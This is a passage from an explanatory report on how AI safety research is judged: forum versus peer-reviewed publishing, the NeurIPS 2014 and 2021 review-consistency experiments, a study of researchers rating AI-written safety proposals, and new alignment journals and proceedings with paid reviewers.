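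Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing creates a moat, because newcomers have to talk to the researchers already in the area, who need not fear that somebody more skilled will make their work obsolete. One commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that researchers who stayed out of academic venues were more vulnerable, because somebody else could publish their ideas and get the credit. Krueger replied that avoiding publication shields people from competition whether or not they intend it to, and that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

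Krueger's evidence is his memory of a few conversations. It shows which reasons some researchers gave, but not how common those reasons were or what the field lost as a result.

The commenters disagreed mainly about whether peer-reviewed publishing takes too much away from research. One had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. This commenter thought that getting some projects into a conference would cut the amount of research by half or more, and that the damage would be worst where it changed what people chose to study. They also said that academics harm their own fields by chasing fashionable subjects and splitting results into too many papers. Someone who wrote for both journals and forums replied that authors easily mistake a forum post for progress when reviewers would quickly show that it duplicates earlier work. They added that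 most of a paper's benefit goes to its readers, so authors who weigh only their own effort and benefit will publish too little. As a compromise, they recommended preprints, which reach academics without the effort of going through review.

Transformer's article from December 2025 reports the same complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. They say newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing techniques because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. An outsider in the LessWrong discussion of Krueger's post said, as an example, that people on the site were applying the mathematics of complex dynamical systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

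These complaints are plausible and come from people who know the older work, but neither source includes a count of how often forum posts miss earlier work. A fair count would also have to include conference papers, since reviewers miss earlier work too. Specialists could take a random sample of forum posts and conference papers that claim new methods and search for earlier versions of those methods.

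The rest of the Transformer article relies mostly on interviews. It argues that a small community whose members share funders, offices and friends can mistake agreement for truth, and that by leaving academia the field also gave up some of the public trust that scientists earn through peer review and long training. The article discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. This funding gives Transformer no obvious reason to exaggerate its criticism, since Coefficient Giving also supports the community the article criticises.

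In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the same community from a social science perspective. They call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a talk announcement from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the forums while looking for like-minded people, choose a career based on what they read there, and later write papers for the same readers.

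*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and colleagues' findings as close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everybody comes to think alike. If so, standing on a forum partly reflects how well somebody fits in. In response, the paper proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their data and other materials so that outsiders could check their claims. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community decides what to believe, but do not test whether those beliefs are correct. They also studied only one community in depth, so their work can't show whether its members rely on reputation more than academics do.

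### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, picked about a tenth of that year's submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They duplicated each chosen paper and assigned the copy to separate reviewers, who were not told about the duplication. Authors knew about both copies and had to answer each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

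| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

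Two committees that each accept a share *a* of papers at random will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, which gives the chance figures. The real committees disagreed only slightly less often than that. If NeurIPS had repeated its review in either year, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. In 2021, some authors put less effort into answering the less favourable reviews, which may have distorted the result slightly.

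Acceptance still gave a funder some information. A paper that one committee accepted in 2021 had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Suppose one applicant has a typical accepted paper and another has a typical rejected one. If new committees judged both papers, they would accept only the first applicant's paper about 42% of the time, make the same decision on both about 50% of the time, and accept only the second applicant's paper about 8% of the time.

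The two committees in 2021 agreed least on the most selective honours. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. If the same is true of forum honours, an invitation that very few people receive may be a weaker credential than its rarity suggests.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases the committees valued the contribution differently, or only one of them had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

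NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold between the experiments without its decisions becoming noticeably less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used reviews from another conference, ICLR, to simulate how often two committees would disagree. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers on each committee, matched the rate that NeurIPS had measured.

Nobody has run such an experiment on the Alignment Forum. It would be difficult because readers see one another's comments and the current score before they vote. Forum voting could be more or less consistent than NeurIPS reviewing, and if readers follow the first few votes, the scores could look consistent without readers judging posts any better.

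### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also used the 2014 data to find out why reviewers disagreed. They split the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* into three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *f* is the part of the score on which reviewers agree, *b* is the reviewer's usual generosity, and *ε* is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after correcting for generosity came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

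This limits how well any credential can predict what an expert will think. A credential that tracked *f* perfectly, and nothing else, would correlate with one reviewer's corrected scores at only √(1.28/2.55), or about 0.71. A lower correlation between a credential such as forum karma and an expert's ratings would partly reflect the expert's personal taste.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with the logarithm of citation counts, so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores did not predict which papers would become influential. The correlation was 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers for which they found later versions. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

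Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the difference may come from the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, which makes any correlation with citations smaller, and citations are a rough measure of quality. LessWrong's karma may likewise be a poor guide to which of the highest-scoring posts are best.

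Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. They warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision can make up most of the record. The same warning applies to judging a newcomer by one popular forum post.

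### How far safety researchers agree

Safety researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected researchers' judgements to test whether AI models can evaluate safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. For each prompt, four of the ten rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

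Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It raised agreement only when researchers felt strongly confident, to 68%, and these cases made up less than a fifth of all judgements.

Baig and colleagues built their final test from the clearest cases, keeping pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would share the first researcher's preference on 77% of these pairs.

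If each pair has a better proposal, and each judge independently picks it with probability *q*, two judges agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

The third column of the table gives the solution for *q*. The last column gives the correlation *r* between two sets of bell-shaped scores that would produce the same agreement, where agreement equals ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Judgements | Agreement | Chance that one judge is right | Equivalent correlation |
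|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 0.09 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 0.54 |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% | 0.75 |

Grants, invitations and acceptances depend on somebody's judgement, so they reflect its errors. If experts pick the better of two ordinary proposals 62% of the time, a credential that perfectly recorded one expert's preferences would also be right 62% of the time. Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are independent, but it helps less if they want different things, because then no single ranking is correct for all of them.

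Both problems occurred in the recorded discussions. In 17% of the disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reviewing could fix many of these. But a second reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new models, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

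The 77% can't be compared directly with the correlation between karma and later votes in LessWrong's first annual review, which was equivalent to about 64% agreement. The gap doesn't show that experts do better than karma, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs that one expert had found easy, whereas the karma figure covers every post on the ballot except one outlier. As the table shows, the same ten researchers look nearly random or quite reliable depending on which pairs one counts. The researchers also judged short proposals without an established reputation behind them, while LessWrong's voters judged finished posts on many subjects and had seen the karma.

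Ten people may not represent the field, and they sometimes rated work outside their specialities. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart in quality, since one model wrote them all and the team had already filtered out weaker ones. But even people who know the work well disagree. In a survey at NeurIPS in 2021, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

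### New journals and proceedings

Even if conference review were consistent, some safety research would still lack a suitable venue. *Whose Safety?* found that 97.1% of the peer-reviewed safety papers it counted appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues, and that 93.8% relied on automated measurements. It found almost nothing on the catastrophic risks that the field uses to explain its importance. If a conceptual argument has not appeared at these venues, that is therefore weak evidence about the argument's quality.

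AAAI, a large general AI conference, held a special track on alignment and published its papers in a separate volume (AAAI, 2025). The track returned in the proceedings of AAAI (2026). The call for papers, reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*, covers topics such as how to model people's differing preferences.

Alignment theorists started their own proceedings to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 update from a conference series on theoretical alignment. The first issue had nine workshop papers. For the second, which accompanied a conference in Berkeley in August 2025, the organisers tried partly anonymous review and paid the reviewers. According to *An Alignment Journal*, reviewers earned $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The total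 came to about $850 a paper. First reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards.

The *Alignment Journal*, which MacKinlay and Riedel announced in early 2026, will use the same two ideas on a larger scale. It may pay $100 for a review plus $20 a page, double the amount for excellent work, and add bonuses for speed and for the public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The organisers eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission. The summaries would give funders something like the public expert reviews that Rohin Shah had thought were too much work to write for free.

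*The Alignment Journal*, a September 2026 announcement, lists the journal's criteria for papers. A paper must be correct, improve the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim must remain significant even if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed from it. Editors will reject without review most benchmark papers, interpretability results that make no formal claim, and surveys without "deep synthesis". An interpretability review like the one Peter Hase wrote in 2021 would therefore need to offer deep synthesis.

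Rejected authors will have more recourse at the journal than they had on the forum. The full board of senior editors hears appeals, and a member of a separate advisory board can hear complaints against the editors. Unknown authors will get less protection than at NeurIPS, because nearly every submission must already be online under its authors' names. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, but the journal will name them by default if it accepts the paper.

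The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who have profiles on the Alignment Forum, and academics such as Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, whose entries list no such profile. This mix should make the journal's judgements somewhat more independent of the forum's. One reader of the first announcement still thought it assumed LessWrong's outlook and would not seem addressed to ordinary academics, and the organisers agreed to use more conventional language.

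MacKinlay and Riedel acknowledged that the journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck" and promised to publish data on its turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. In September 2026 it was inviting submissions of selected papers, and planned to open to everyone in October. Once it has enough submissions, it could also send a sample to two sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did. The organisers consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable for reviewers' pay, so a second review of 50 papers would cost about $150,000.
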